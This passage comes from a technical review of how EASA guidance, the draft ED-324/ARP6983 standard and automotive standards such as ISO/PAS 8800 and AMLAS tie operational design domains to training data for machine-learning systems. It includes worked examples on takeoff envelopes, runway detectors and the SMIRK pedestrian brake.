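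No tested method isolated even a subset of the influence factors, although ideally a method would isolate them one at a time. Most of the tools were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness. The consortium dismissed few methods and called the results encouraging, but concluded that their output remains "fuzzy" and needs rigorous expert analysis. An applicant therefore cannot establish that a data set is complete or representative by passing a box count or a goodness-of-fit test alone. An expert still has to justify the choice of parameters, intervals and expected frequencies, and a regulator has to judge that justification.

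The three cases also differ in how directly the methods apply. ACAS Xu takes a few numbers as input, such as speeds, angles and a distance, which are also the parameters of its ODD. A box count therefore applies directly to the network's input space, whereas for photographs it applies only to their labels.

The consortium recommends basing the assessment on both the ODD and the trained model. The ODD supplies requirements before data collection, and the model's errors later show where the data set needs changing. This is sensible engineering, but it alters the proportions in the data. If a team adds low-sun images because the detector fails on them, the frequency of those images will partly reflect how difficult they are for the detector. The data set may then train a better model but be less representative of the conditions in service.

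### Ranges, distributions and rare cases

EASA's definition of the ODD includes both the "range and distribution" of the operating parameters, but its other definitions do not all use both:

| Term | Criterion | What the criterion refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Outside the range of at least one ODD parameter | The permitted ranges |
| Out of distribution | Sampled from a distribution other than that of the training data | The training distribution |
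| Edge case | Rare with respect to one ODD parameter | The distribution of that parameter |
| Corner case | Rare with respect to each of two or more ODD parameters | The distributions of those parameters |
| Generalisation capability | Good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data | The training distribution |

Whether a data point is an outlier depends only on the ODD's parameter ranges, so a change in how often low sun occurs produces no outliers. EASA lists monitoring the ODD and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as separate operational requirements, so an applicant who builds only one of the two checks has not met them. The glossary also has terms for data that seem to lie inside the ODD but do not belong there, either because the record contains an error or the ODD lacks a parameter.

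Taken literally, the definition of out-of-distribution data can cover every image from service when a team deliberately collects extra examples of rare conditions. Suppose the company raises the share of low-sun images in its training set to 20%, while the share in service stays at 1%. Service images then come from a different distribution than the training images, so even those taken at noon count as out of distribution.

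"Rare" is ambiguous as well, because EASA does not specify whether it means rare in the data or rare in service. Low sun might appear in only 1% of training images but on 30% of an airline's winter landings, which would make it an edge case in the data but routine for crews. The guidance asks for tests of the model's stability on nominal, edge and corner cases, so a company that identifies edge cases from its own data may run only a few special tests on a condition that crews meet regularly.

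Werner and colleagues included the distribution column in their ODD table because they read EASA's wording as a requirement. They criticise the ODD that the MLEAP consortium wrote for ACAS Xu because it gives ranges for six parameters but no distributions. They also object that it omits aircraft type, so the data could include helicopters, which the network might not suit. The objection about aircraft type is strong, but the one about distributions largely applies to their own work too. In their table for the network that gives horizontal advice, 11 of the 18 rows have no distribution, and the other seven are marked "constant" because the parameter has only one permitted value.

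Werner and colleagues explain that they can fill in the remaining rows of their table only after collecting the data. But a data set will always match a distribution copied from it. For the distribution to act as a requirement, the team has to take the expected frequencies from another source, such as air traffic records, and write them down before collection. Werner and colleagues leave the row for turning capability blank, although they argue that specifying its distribution prevents a data set dominated by straight flight.

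They also found it unclear whether EASA would accept an ODD derived from collected data, so they derived theirs from the system's requirements. The same uncertainty affects the distribution column, because a company could enter either the frequencies it needs or those in the data it collected, and a reader of the table could not tell which it had used.

### Uniform sampling and sampling by frequency

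According to EASA, checking representativeness means verifying that the data come from the input space "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" and independently. In statistics, sampling uniformly from a range makes a value equally likely to fall in any interval of equal width. Sampling according to the distribution in service differs from this unless all conditions are equally common, because it produces more images of common conditions than of rare ones.

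Suppose the sun's elevation at landing ranges from 0° to 60° and "low" means below 10°. A uniform design puts one image in six in the low-sun group, or about 16,700 out of 100,000. A design based on service, with low sun on 1% of landings, puts 1,000 there. Assume again that the detector misses 1 runway in 1,000 in high sun and 1 in 50 in low sun. The uniform test set gives an overall miss rate of 0.42%, more than three times the 0.12% the airline will experience. But it contains about 333 low-sun misses, compared with 20 in the service-based set. Chance typically changes a count of 333 by about 5% and a count of 20 by about 22%, so the uniform set gives a much more reliable miss rate for low sun.

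EASA's phrase is consistent on one reading. If engineers list all the landings in service and give each an equal chance of selection, the sampling is uniform over landings, and the resulting conditions follow the service distribution. The words in brackets favour this reading. But the text refers to sampling from the input space, which contains possible inputs, not actual landings. The glossary has a similar problem. It defines a data set as representative when the distribution of its key characteristics resembles the "actual input state space", but a space has no distribution until someone assigns frequencies to the inputs in it.

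The ambiguity matters in practice because EASA wants the training, validation and test sets to each be complete and representative. If a team removes noon landings to get an even plot, its data move away from the frequencies in service, and restoring those frequencies may empty the rare boxes again. One data set can meet both requirements if it is large enough. If the rarest box accounts for 1 landing in 100,000 and needs 100 images, the team needs around 10 million images in total. Stratified sampling, which EASA lists among the collection methods, needs fewer images. The team takes a chosen number of images from each group, measures the miss rate in each and then weights the rates by the frequencies in service. This works only if the team keeps a record of those frequencies, because they can't be recovered from a data set with altered proportions.

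### The bound on generalisation

Objective LM-04 asks the applicant for a limit on the generalisation gap. EASA defines the gap G as the absolute difference between the error rate on the training data, E_in, and the expected error rate in operation, E_out. The applicant should show that

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the largest gap the applicant tolerates and δ is the accepted probability that the gap is larger. The probability P covers the different training sets that the team might have drawn from the input space χ.

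But χ is only a set of possible inputs. The formula also needs a distribution over χ, which determines the error that the bound limits. If inputs are sampled uniformly, the bound limits the average error with all conditions weighted equally. If they are sampled by how often they occur in service, it limits R(P_op). If they are the company's actual photographs, it limits only R(P_data). EASA's description of E_out as the operational error therefore assumes that P_data and P_op are the same.

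One of the bounds that EASA quotes uses the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. For a training set of n examples it is

G < √[(d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

For 100,000 images, δ = 0.05 and a modest d of 1,000, the limit is about 0.23, which would allow an error rate 23 percentage points higher than in training. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large for neural networks unless the amount of data is unreasonably large. The MLEAP consortium also found that some bounds based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a model with a better bound may perform worse on new data.

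An applicant can instead obtain a bound from a large separate test set, however complex the model is. Hoeffding's inequality gives ε = √[log(2/δ) / 2n]. With 10,000 independent test images, the measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). This is much tighter, but still wide for a detector that should miss about one runway in a thousand.

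Neither formula has a term for differences between conditions during data collection and conditions in service. EASA also asks the applicant to verify the bound on the test set, but this check cannot reveal such differences if the test images come from the same flights as the training images.

### Proposed rules

EASA has since begun to turn the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The notice proposes detailed specifications, means of compliance and guidance for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA drafted them in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the notice as the first step of a rulemaking task, with three months for comments. EASA planned a second proposal for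 2026.

The operational domain remains central to this work. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists it among the main subjects of the notice. A 2026 paper that EASA submitted to the International Civil Aviation Organization describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". This short description does not mention data distribution.

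EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August 2026 on a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to systems that operate with a human at a distance or with none present. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions. The model's behaviour influences which situations it encounters during training, so the training distribution changes as the model improves. To collect data in accordance with an ODD, the team then has to check which parts of the domain the model has stopped visiting, as well as choose flights and photographs.

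## Data categories for the draft aviation standard, worked through on a flight envelope

EASA's guidance sets objectives for applicants and leaves much of the method to industry. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing a joint standard (ED-324 for EUROCAE, ARP6983 for SAE) with a process that applicants could follow. Kaakai and colleagues drew their 2023 scheme from the work of the joint committee's group on operational design domains, and they call the approach one of the cornerstones of the future standard. The scheme sorts data by where they lie relative to a written domain and by whether the developers used them to build the model.

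### A domain for each layer of the system

Kaakai and colleagues start from the aircraft's flight envelope and pass parts of it down through the layers of the design. The ML constituent and each model inside it have their own ODDs. These can differ because the constituent also contains ordinary data processing, which can intercept an input before it reaches the model.

In the example, the aircraft uses the constituent during takeoff. The constituent's ODD runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 ft below sea level to 15,000 ft above it. The ODD excludes the combination of Mach 0 and 15,000 ft, because an aircraft could only stand still at that altitude on a runway, and no runway is that high.

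The developers then find they have too few records of takeoffs from below sea level to train a model on them. They restrict the model's ODD to altitudes of 0 ft and above, and leave the constituent's ODD unchanged. Anyone who compares the two ODDs can see the missing strip, which is 1,300 ft of the 16,300 ft altitude range, or 8%, and can trace it to the lack of records. The constituent must still handle takeoffs in that strip, so the developers must provide another function for them, such as a conventional calculation. If they later collect enough records, they can extend the model's ODD downwards without changing what the aircraft's makers asked for.

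A domain computed from the records, as Christensen and colleagues propose for other systems, might have stopped at about the same altitude, but it would not have shown that the aircraft also has to use lower runways. The exact limit also needs care, because a limit of 0 ft would exclude Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which lies about 11 ft below sea level. Schiphol is one of Europe's busiest airports, so records for it should be plentiful.

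### The categories

The scheme has seven categories if feasible and infeasible corner cases count separately. The examples below are classified relative to the model's ODD.

| Category | Definition | Takeoff example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the domain and correct with respect to the requirements | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with exactly one parameter at a permitted extreme | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
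| Feasible corner case | Parameters at their extremes in a combination the domain includes | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Parameters at their extremes in a combination the domain excludes | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.45 at 5,000 ft |
| Inlier | In the interior of the domain only because of an error in handling the data | Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft, when the true altitude was 20,000 ft |
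| Novelty | Inside the domain as written, but outside it if the developers had included a parameter they overlooked | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

The formal definition of a corner case requires at least one parameter at an extreme, which would make every edge case a corner case. Kaakai and colleagues must mean two or more, though, because they say that the categories do not overlap, and corner cases in the worked example always have two parameters at their extremes.

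An edge case in this scheme can be common. Every takeoff begins with the aircraft standing still at Mach 0, the lowest permitted value, so every takeoff includes at least one edge case. EASA uses similar terms but defines edge cases by rarity, and would not count a stationary aircraft as one. A developer's promise to test "all edge cases" therefore means different things under the two definitions.

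A point's category also depends on which layer's domain it is classified against. Mach 0.1 at 0 ft is an edge case for the model, whose ODD stops at sea level, but nominal for the constituent. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft is an outlier for the model and a feasible corner case for the constituent. If a log entry records only "outlier", an investigator therefore cannot tell whether the aircraft left its permitted conditions or merely entered a region the constituent must handle without the model.

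Kaakai and colleagues also divide data into four kinds. In-sample data are those that the developers used during learning, and out-of-sample data are those that they did not use but that the model will have to process in service. Together these two kinds make up the model's ODD. The other two kinds are data outside the model's ODD but inside the constituent's, and data outside both. Kaakai and colleagues count the test data as in-sample, whereas machine learning researchers usually call held-out test data out-of-sample.

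### Three mistakes in the takeoff example

Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. When one does, the constituent receives data from outside its ODD, and no one can tell from the data alone who made the mistake. If the constituent was designed only for other aircraft, the operator should not have installed it. If the makers intended it for cargo aircraft, they missed a requirement, and the ODD in actual use extends to Mach 0.5. They could also add takeoff weight to the ODD as a parameter and permit speeds above Mach 0.4 only for heavy aircraft.

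Raising the constituent's limit to Mach 0.5 gives the model no new training data, so the model's ODD has to stay at Mach 0.4 until the developers collect records of faster takeoffs and retrain the model. A takeoff at Mach 0.45, which was outside both domains before the change, is now inside the constituent's domain but still outside the model's, like a takeoff from below sea level.

The second mistake occurs in data preparation. A scaling error turns a record of Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, far outside the takeoff domain, into one of Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft, well inside it. The altered record passes a range check, and the model may then respond at 2,000 ft in a way that would be appropriate at 20,000 ft. Kaakai and colleagues call such a record an inlier.

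The third mistake is to describe the domain by speed and altitude but not air temperature. The correct response may depend on temperature, but the model receives only speed and altitude, so for the same values of those two it gives the same response on a cold day and a hot one. In the example, Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in warm air produces a response that would suit Mach 0.225 at the same altitude.

Those figures exaggerate the effect if temperature acts only through the speed of sound, which is proportional to the square root of absolute temperature. Lowering the Mach number from 0.3 to 0.225 at the same airspeed would require the speed of sound to be a third higher, and so the absolute temperature to be 78% higher. The standard temperature at 14,000 ft is about −13 °C, or 260 K, so the air would have to be at about 190 °C. A day 30 °C warmer than standard lowers Mach 0.3 only to about 0.28.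 But warm air is also thinner and reduces engine thrust, so leaving out temperature can still cause serious errors.

### The response to each combination

Kaakai and colleagues combine the categories with the kinds of data in two tables and list effects, requirements and possible countermeasures for each combination. They present the entries as examples, so a developer cannot treat them as a complete checklist. In condensed form, the main entries are:

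| Where the data lie | Category | What can go wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ODD, in-sample | Nominal | Poor results on particular known inputs | Recognise those inputs, then filter or replace them or switch to a backup |
| Model's ODD, out-of-sample | Nominal | Poor results in some regions | Monitor for those regions and for drift in the distribution, check outputs, use another function |
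| Model's ODD, out-of-sample | Edge case or feasible corner case | Malfunction of the model | Monitor extreme values, keep the aircraft within its envelope, switch to a backup |
| Constituent's ODD, outside the model's | Nominal, edge case, feasible corner case or outlier | Malfunction of the model if it receives them | Let the constituent accept them but keep them from the model |
| Outside the constituent's ODD | Any | Malfunction of the constituent | Let the surrounding subsystem detect them and use another function |
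| In-sample | Novelty, outlier or inlier | Wrong behaviour learned from the data | Exclude them from the training data |
| Model's ODD, out-of-sample | Novelty | Incorrect response | Identify the missing parameter during development, check outputs in service |
| Model's ODD, out-of-sample | Inlier | Incorrect response | Compare inputs from dissimilar sources |

Some combinations are empty by definition, because outliers for the model always lie outside the model's ODD, and inliers and novelty data always lie inside it.

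For a takeoff at −500 ft, the constituent must accept the input, but its preprocessing must keep it from the model and pass the task to another function. For a takeoff at Mach 0.6, beyond even the extended limit for cargo aircraft, the constituent should not receive the input, and the surrounding subsystem has to choose an alternative. A single "out of domain" alarm would not distinguish these two cases. Kaakai and colleagues also want developers to analyse outliers found in service in case the ODD should have included them, as with the cargo aircraft.

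Cross-checking can catch the altitude error if it occurs in flight. A second altitude from satellite positioning would differ from the false one by 18,000 ft. But if both values pass through the same faulty conversion, they will match, so the sources have to be independent up to the point of comparison.

Novelty data are hard to exclude from training because, by definition, they look nominal under the domain as written. A developer who could pick them out would already know which parameter was missing. In practice, excluding them depends on searching for missing parameters, a step Kaakai and colleagues consider particularly important here.

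They also warn that novelty "may not be detectable through operational monitoring", because if a monitor could detect such data, the developers would already have included the relevant features among the parameters. This argument is convincing for the takeoff model when the monitor receives only speed and altitude, because the cold day and the hot day then produce identical inputs. But airliners also measure outside air temperature, and a monitor that received it could detect the difference even if nobody had listed temperature in the ODD.

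The argument is weaker still for cameras. Snow changes the pixels that the runway detector receives, even if the company has written nothing about snow, and a monitor for unusual images may raise an alarm without identifying the cause. The company never decided whether to permit snow, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about how to classify the snowy landing. It is novelty if the company would have excluded snow had it considered it, and nominal and out-of-sample if the company would have permitted it.

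When novelty data cannot be detected from the input, a monitor may still detect its effect on the output. Kaakai and colleagues suggest checking whether the output stays within a permitted range and switching to a backup if it does not. A wrong output within the range would pass this check.

### Two meanings of "out-of-sample"

Kaakai and colleagues write that one can reasonably expect acceptable generalisation, with a corresponding guarantee, on out-of-sample data. Their definition requires only that the data lie inside the model's ODD and that the developers did not use them, so it covers two quite different situations.

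Suppose all the training and test records come from airports between sea level and 6,000 ft. A later takeoff from one of those airports is inside the model's ODD and out-of-sample, but it comes from roughly the same distribution as the records, so the usual generalisation claims apply to it. A takeoff from El Alto in Bolivia, at about 13,300 ft, is also inside the ODD and out-of-sample, but no record resembles it, and no statistical bound derived from the lower airports covers it.

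If 2% of takeoffs in service are from airports above 6,000 ft and the model fails on half of them, it fails on at least 1% of all takeoffs, no matter how well it performed in tests on data from lower airports.

The model may perform well at El Alto, since the physics of takeoff changes fairly smoothly with altitude. The developers could support that expectation with simulation, flight trials or an analysis of how the model extrapolates. Each is a separate argument that somebody has to make, and the label "out-of-sample" does not indicate that it is needed. Monitoring for drift, which Kaakai and colleagues list for nominal out-of-sample data, could reveal that the aircraft has begun to use high airports, but only once it is in service.

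Under the scheme, developers can already respond well to missing data by narrowing the model's ODD, as they did when they set its lower limit at sea level. However, they cannot tell from the categories when to do this. If nobody had noticed the shortage of data below sea level, takeoffs there would have stayed in the model's ODD as out-of-sample data, and the model would have seemed as able to generalise to them as to the rest of that category. It would help to split the out-of-sample category in two, so that developers could label permitted conditions that the data cover separately from those they do not. For the second group, developers would have to collect data, narrow the model's ODD or justify the extrapolation.

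Checking coverage can fairly be treated as a separate task from the scheme, and under EASA's completeness requirement the uncovered group should be nearly empty. In 2023, however, Kaakai and colleagues noted that no aviation standard contained a rigorous process for verifying the coverage of a constituent's ODD. They planned to define one, and to formalise the categories so that engineers could check whether together they cover a domain. They also acknowledged that validation of the scheme rests largely on agreement within the committee and, eventually, on endorsement by regulators. Practitioners were applying the scheme to collision avoidance, safe flight termination and the spacing of aircraft on approach. These trials can show that engineers find the categories usable, but not that systems developed with them fail less often.

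### Scope and status of ED-324/ARP6983

The committee began work in June 2019, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its first publication, in April 2021, explained why existing standards were not enough for machine learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes one reason. Testers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests exercise, and unexercised code reveals a missing test. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. This measure cannot reveal an untested operating condition, so developers have to look for gaps by comparing the data with the domain.

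In the draft's workflow, as *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes it, developers derive the constituent's ODD from the system's ODD and other requirements, and derive the data set from the constituent's ODD. They then train the model and implement it on the aircraft's hardware.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a set of slides that the committee presented to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out the scope of the standard's first issue. The first issue covers airborne and air traffic systems, and crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It applies only to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after deployment. It excludes information security, human factors and the most safety-critical functions. Aviation assigns development assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down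 to E, for those with no effect on safety, and the first issue covers nothing above level C or its equivalents for air traffic systems. If a hazard analysis put the runway detector at level A or B, its makers could not use the standard for it.

Within this scope, the committee has had to decide what it means for a model to be correct. Pai's *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, an August 2023 message to a system safety mailing list, reported that members already disagreed over whether a model has a failure rate at all. The 2025 slides describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but they also equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors. Under a threshold such as one error in 1,000 takeoffs, whether a model counts as correct depends on the mix of takeoffs in the test.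 The standard will therefore need to specify that mix or set a threshold for each part of the domain.

The standard's publication date has slipped several times. In 2024 the committee was expected to release a first public version in the second quarter of 2025. An SAE ballot that ended on 7 April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments from 1 August until mid-September. The target then moved to June 2026, and later to the third quarter of that year. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. No notice of publication had appeared by early December. The committee plans companion reports on use cases and reinforcement learning for June 2027. EASA has already referred to the draft in its proposed rules.

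Companies can seek approval without the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace agreed with the FAA on a method of compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function because the pilot remains in control and can ignore the advice. Its submission described the ODD, the training data and the test results separately.

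## How automotive standards connect the operational domain to training data

SAE J3016 defines the ODD for a driving automation system or a single feature of one, so one car can have several ODDs. A pedestrian emergency brake might be limited to daylight while the lane-keeping system in the same car also works at night. Testers check each feature in scenarios, which are sequences of events, such as a person stepping onto the road 40 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Separate documents cover how to write down the ODD, how to search for dangerous scenarios and how to collect data. The main international document on data appeared only in December 2024.

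### From conditions to scenarios

ISO 34503, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives developers a common structure for writing an ODD. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). An ODD written this way is a set of permitted conditions, as in aviation. The standard belongs to a series on test scenarios, and testers choose scenarios that fall within the permitted conditions.

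In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes treating the ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines possible movements of the vehicle and other road users with an environment, such as a motorway with at least 500 lux of light. Logical conditions remove implausible combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway from the side. A function then links each scenario to the recorded data that show it, so a team can find scenarios with too little data or none. Rabe also wants to check that the data represent the ODD without bias, but the team would need scenario frequencies from another source to do this. Rabe still plans to measure the method's effect on model performance, using public driving data sets such as KITTI and nuScenes.

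ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the difference with a road sign that means "stop" but was absent from a model's training data. The gap in the training data is a weakness, and encountering the sign triggers it. The model then gives a wrong output and the car may fail to stop, even though its camera and computer work correctly. If the model mistakes the sign for another that also means "stop", the error causes no hazard.

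Under ISO 21448, developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They test the system in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They must then show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and keep monitoring vehicles in service.

"Known" scenarios here are those the engineers have identified, which may differ from those in the training data. Engineers can list a child running out from behind a bus as a hazard without having any images of it. The data may also include hundreds of people carrying umbrellas although nobody has thought of umbrellas as a possible cause of error. A team can therefore use a list of known scenarios to decide which data to look for, but it still has to search the data set for them.

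### Data requirements in ISO/PAS 8800

Rabe criticises ISO 21448 for not explicitly supporting data set management, and says more generally that current safety standards do not define requirements for machine learning. The general claim is out of date. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI and has a full chapter on data. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a type of document that ISO can issue before a full standard exists. According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds.

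To connect the operational domain to training data, developers first define the AI system's input space. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives an example that divides this space in two. The semantic input space covers the conditions in which the vehicle must operate, written as an ODD in the structure of ISO 34503. The syntactic input space covers the sensor data's format and characteristics, such as image size and resolution. Developers refine both as they learn which conditions affect the system's output.

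They then derive safety requirements for the AI system, and from these the requirements for the data set. ISO/PAS 8800 makes several steps mandatory:

- Developers must analyse the data set for shortcomings that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement.
- The data requirements must address those shortcomings and specify countermeasures.
- Each data requirement must be traceable to the AI safety requirements.
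- If the system meets its safety requirements in only part of the input space, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the vehicle.

Teams must therefore trace data to the safety requirements, which in turn connect it to the ODD. If the safety requirements omit a condition in the ODD, a team could trace every data requirement correctly and still collect no data for that condition.

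Hawkins starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and converts it into a permissible probability of missing any one sign, which requires an estimate of how many signs the vehicle will meet. If the limit is one miss per 1,000 miles and the vehicle meets 200 signs in that distance, it may miss 0.5% of them. In a town where it meets 800 signs over the same distance, it may miss only 0.125%, although the ODD permits both routes. A safety requirement can therefore depend on how often the vehicle encounters an object, even when the ODD contains no frequencies.

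In ISO's draft text, the headings on data distributions, out-of-distribution data and distributional shift appear in an informative annex, which gives advice but sets no requirements.

### Four kinds of data requirement

For its data requirements, the traffic-sign example uses four criteria that the University of York had published earlier. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out six stages for building a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also relies on a safety case, but for the whole product. AMLAS covers only the part that uses machine learning. Its third stage requires developers to specify four properties of their data:

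| Property | What developers specify | Example | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data must match the intended operating domain | Cameras placed as on the real vehicle, so no aerial views | The domain and the sensor |
| Completeness | Which measurable dimensions of the domain the data must cover | Sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads, street lighting | The domain |
| Accuracy | How correct the data and labels must be | A fixed rule for marking the position of a partly hidden pedestrian | Neither domain nor frequencies |
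| Balance | How samples must be distributed in the data set | Enough female patients in medical data | Frequencies in the data |

The medical example comes from a model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data, although doctors would use the model for both sexes.

Of the four, only balance directly concerns frequencies, and it often means equal numbers in each class. None of the four explicitly requires the frequencies in the data to match those in service, a match EASA calls representativeness. A team could specify this match in a balance requirement, but AMLAS does not require it to. The verification data are also deliberately unrepresentative. Hawkins and colleagues want an independent team to look for realistic ways to make the model fail, such as an oncoming vehicle on the wrong side of an icy road in fog. Testing on such images helps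 find weaknesses, but the resulting error rate does not estimate the error rate in ordinary driving.

Completeness is hard to achieve because the number of combinations multiplies with each added factor, as it does in EASA's box counts. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems cannot cover every combination, and expect developers to identify the gaps and justify them.

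Hawkins applies the four properties to a detector for British roads, using about 52,000 images from Germany in 43 classes. The completeness requirement calls for samples of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The listed levels of these six features give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 if each is needed for all 43 classes. Even if a quarter of them could never occur, the rest would outnumber the images. Hawkins checks the distribution of the features, which is a much weaker test than checking each combination, and then adds synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain.

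The relevance requirement permits only signs found on UK roads, so the team removes German signs that fall outside this domain. British signs with no German equivalent will still be missing from the data. To meet the balance requirement, the team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs. Both steps change the frequencies in the data, and merging the classes also prevents the detector from distinguishing deer warnings from cattle warnings.

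### What the ODD can specify about images

Abrecht and colleagues explain why such lists of features are always incomplete. A description of a road junction for a route planner might include lanes, traffic lights and road users. For a camera, it would also need lighting, weather, colours and textures. The possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite, so nobody can fully specify what the images will contain. In their view, the ODD can only determine the strategy for collecting data. It might require recordings at junctions in rain, at night and in several countries, and the recordings would also capture details that nobody listed, such as reflections in a puddle or a poster on a bus shelter.

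For this reason they favour recording in varied real conditions over test tracks and synthetic images. The claim that nobody can specify image content is true of real roads but not of simulators, where a program generates every pixel. Simulated images, however, contain only the variation that the program includes, which may leave out too much of what appears on a real street.

Separating named conditions from sensor data also helps a team correct a mismatch between the development data and the data the system receives in service. If the ODD permits snow but the development data contain none, the team needs recordings in snow. If the mismatch arose because the company changed its camera, more driving with the old camera will not correct it.

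Abrecht and colleagues also describe a legitimate reason for events to appear in training data at different frequencies than in service. Safety engineers typically calculate risk as exposure multiplied by severity, whereas standard training gives every example the same weight. Developers can include extra examples of rare but severe cases, which produces an "adjusted exposure". A child running into the road may then appear far more often in the training data than in traffic. This can make the model safer, but the proportions in the data reflect both how often an event happens and how much harm it does.

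### SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine learning in a pedestrian emergency brake, following both AMLAS and ISO 21448. The system, SMIRK, exists only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the detection passes this check and satisfies a few simple rules, such as that a pedestrian cannot be in mid-air.

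The developers kept the ODD very small so they could finish the safety case. It covers single-lane rural asphalt roads with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. The car travels at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The developers concluded from the simulator's catalogue of figures that the pedestrians in this domain are men and women in three styles of clothing, boys, and male road workers.

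They simulated 616 scenarios for each of eight figures, with different speeds, angles and distances, 4,928 in all. Another 100 scenarios showed simple shapes crossing the road, to test whether the car would brake for things that are not people. Because the scenery hardly varied, the developers kept each figure in only one of three data sets:

| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development (training and validation) | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
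| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

One data requirement was that the images include every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The three data sets together meet this requirement, but the training set contains only three of the eight pedestrian figures, none of them a child or a road worker. This would not satisfy EASA's guidance, which requires the training set to be complete by itself.

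The figures on demographic balance have the same weakness. Borg and colleagues wanted the mix of pedestrians to resemble that in fatal accidents in Sweden, but with more women to reduce possible bias. Their full data set is 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children, compared with 57%, 31% and 12% in fatal accidents and 39%, 38% and 23% in the population. Using fatal accidents is an example of adjusted exposure, because it accounts for both how often people are hit and how badly. But the development set has two men, one woman and no children, so the developers did not train the model on the mix they had justified.

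#### The out-of-distribution detector

The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It learns to do this well for images like those in its training data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar image. SMIRK rejects an image if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004.

The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This version showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, which take the car outside its ODD, but a cone on the road changed too little of the image to stand out. They then gave it only the area around the detected object, stretched to the typical proportions of a pedestrian. The new version rejected all the simple shapes in the verification data, but its input includes much less of the sky and road from which it could recognise nightfall. A car on real roads would therefore need a separate check that it is still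 inside its ODD.

On the verification data, SMIRK met its limit on false detections only with the detector switched on:

| Measure | Limit | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% (165 images) | 3.2% (2,927 images) |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% (330 images) | 0.015% (23 images) |

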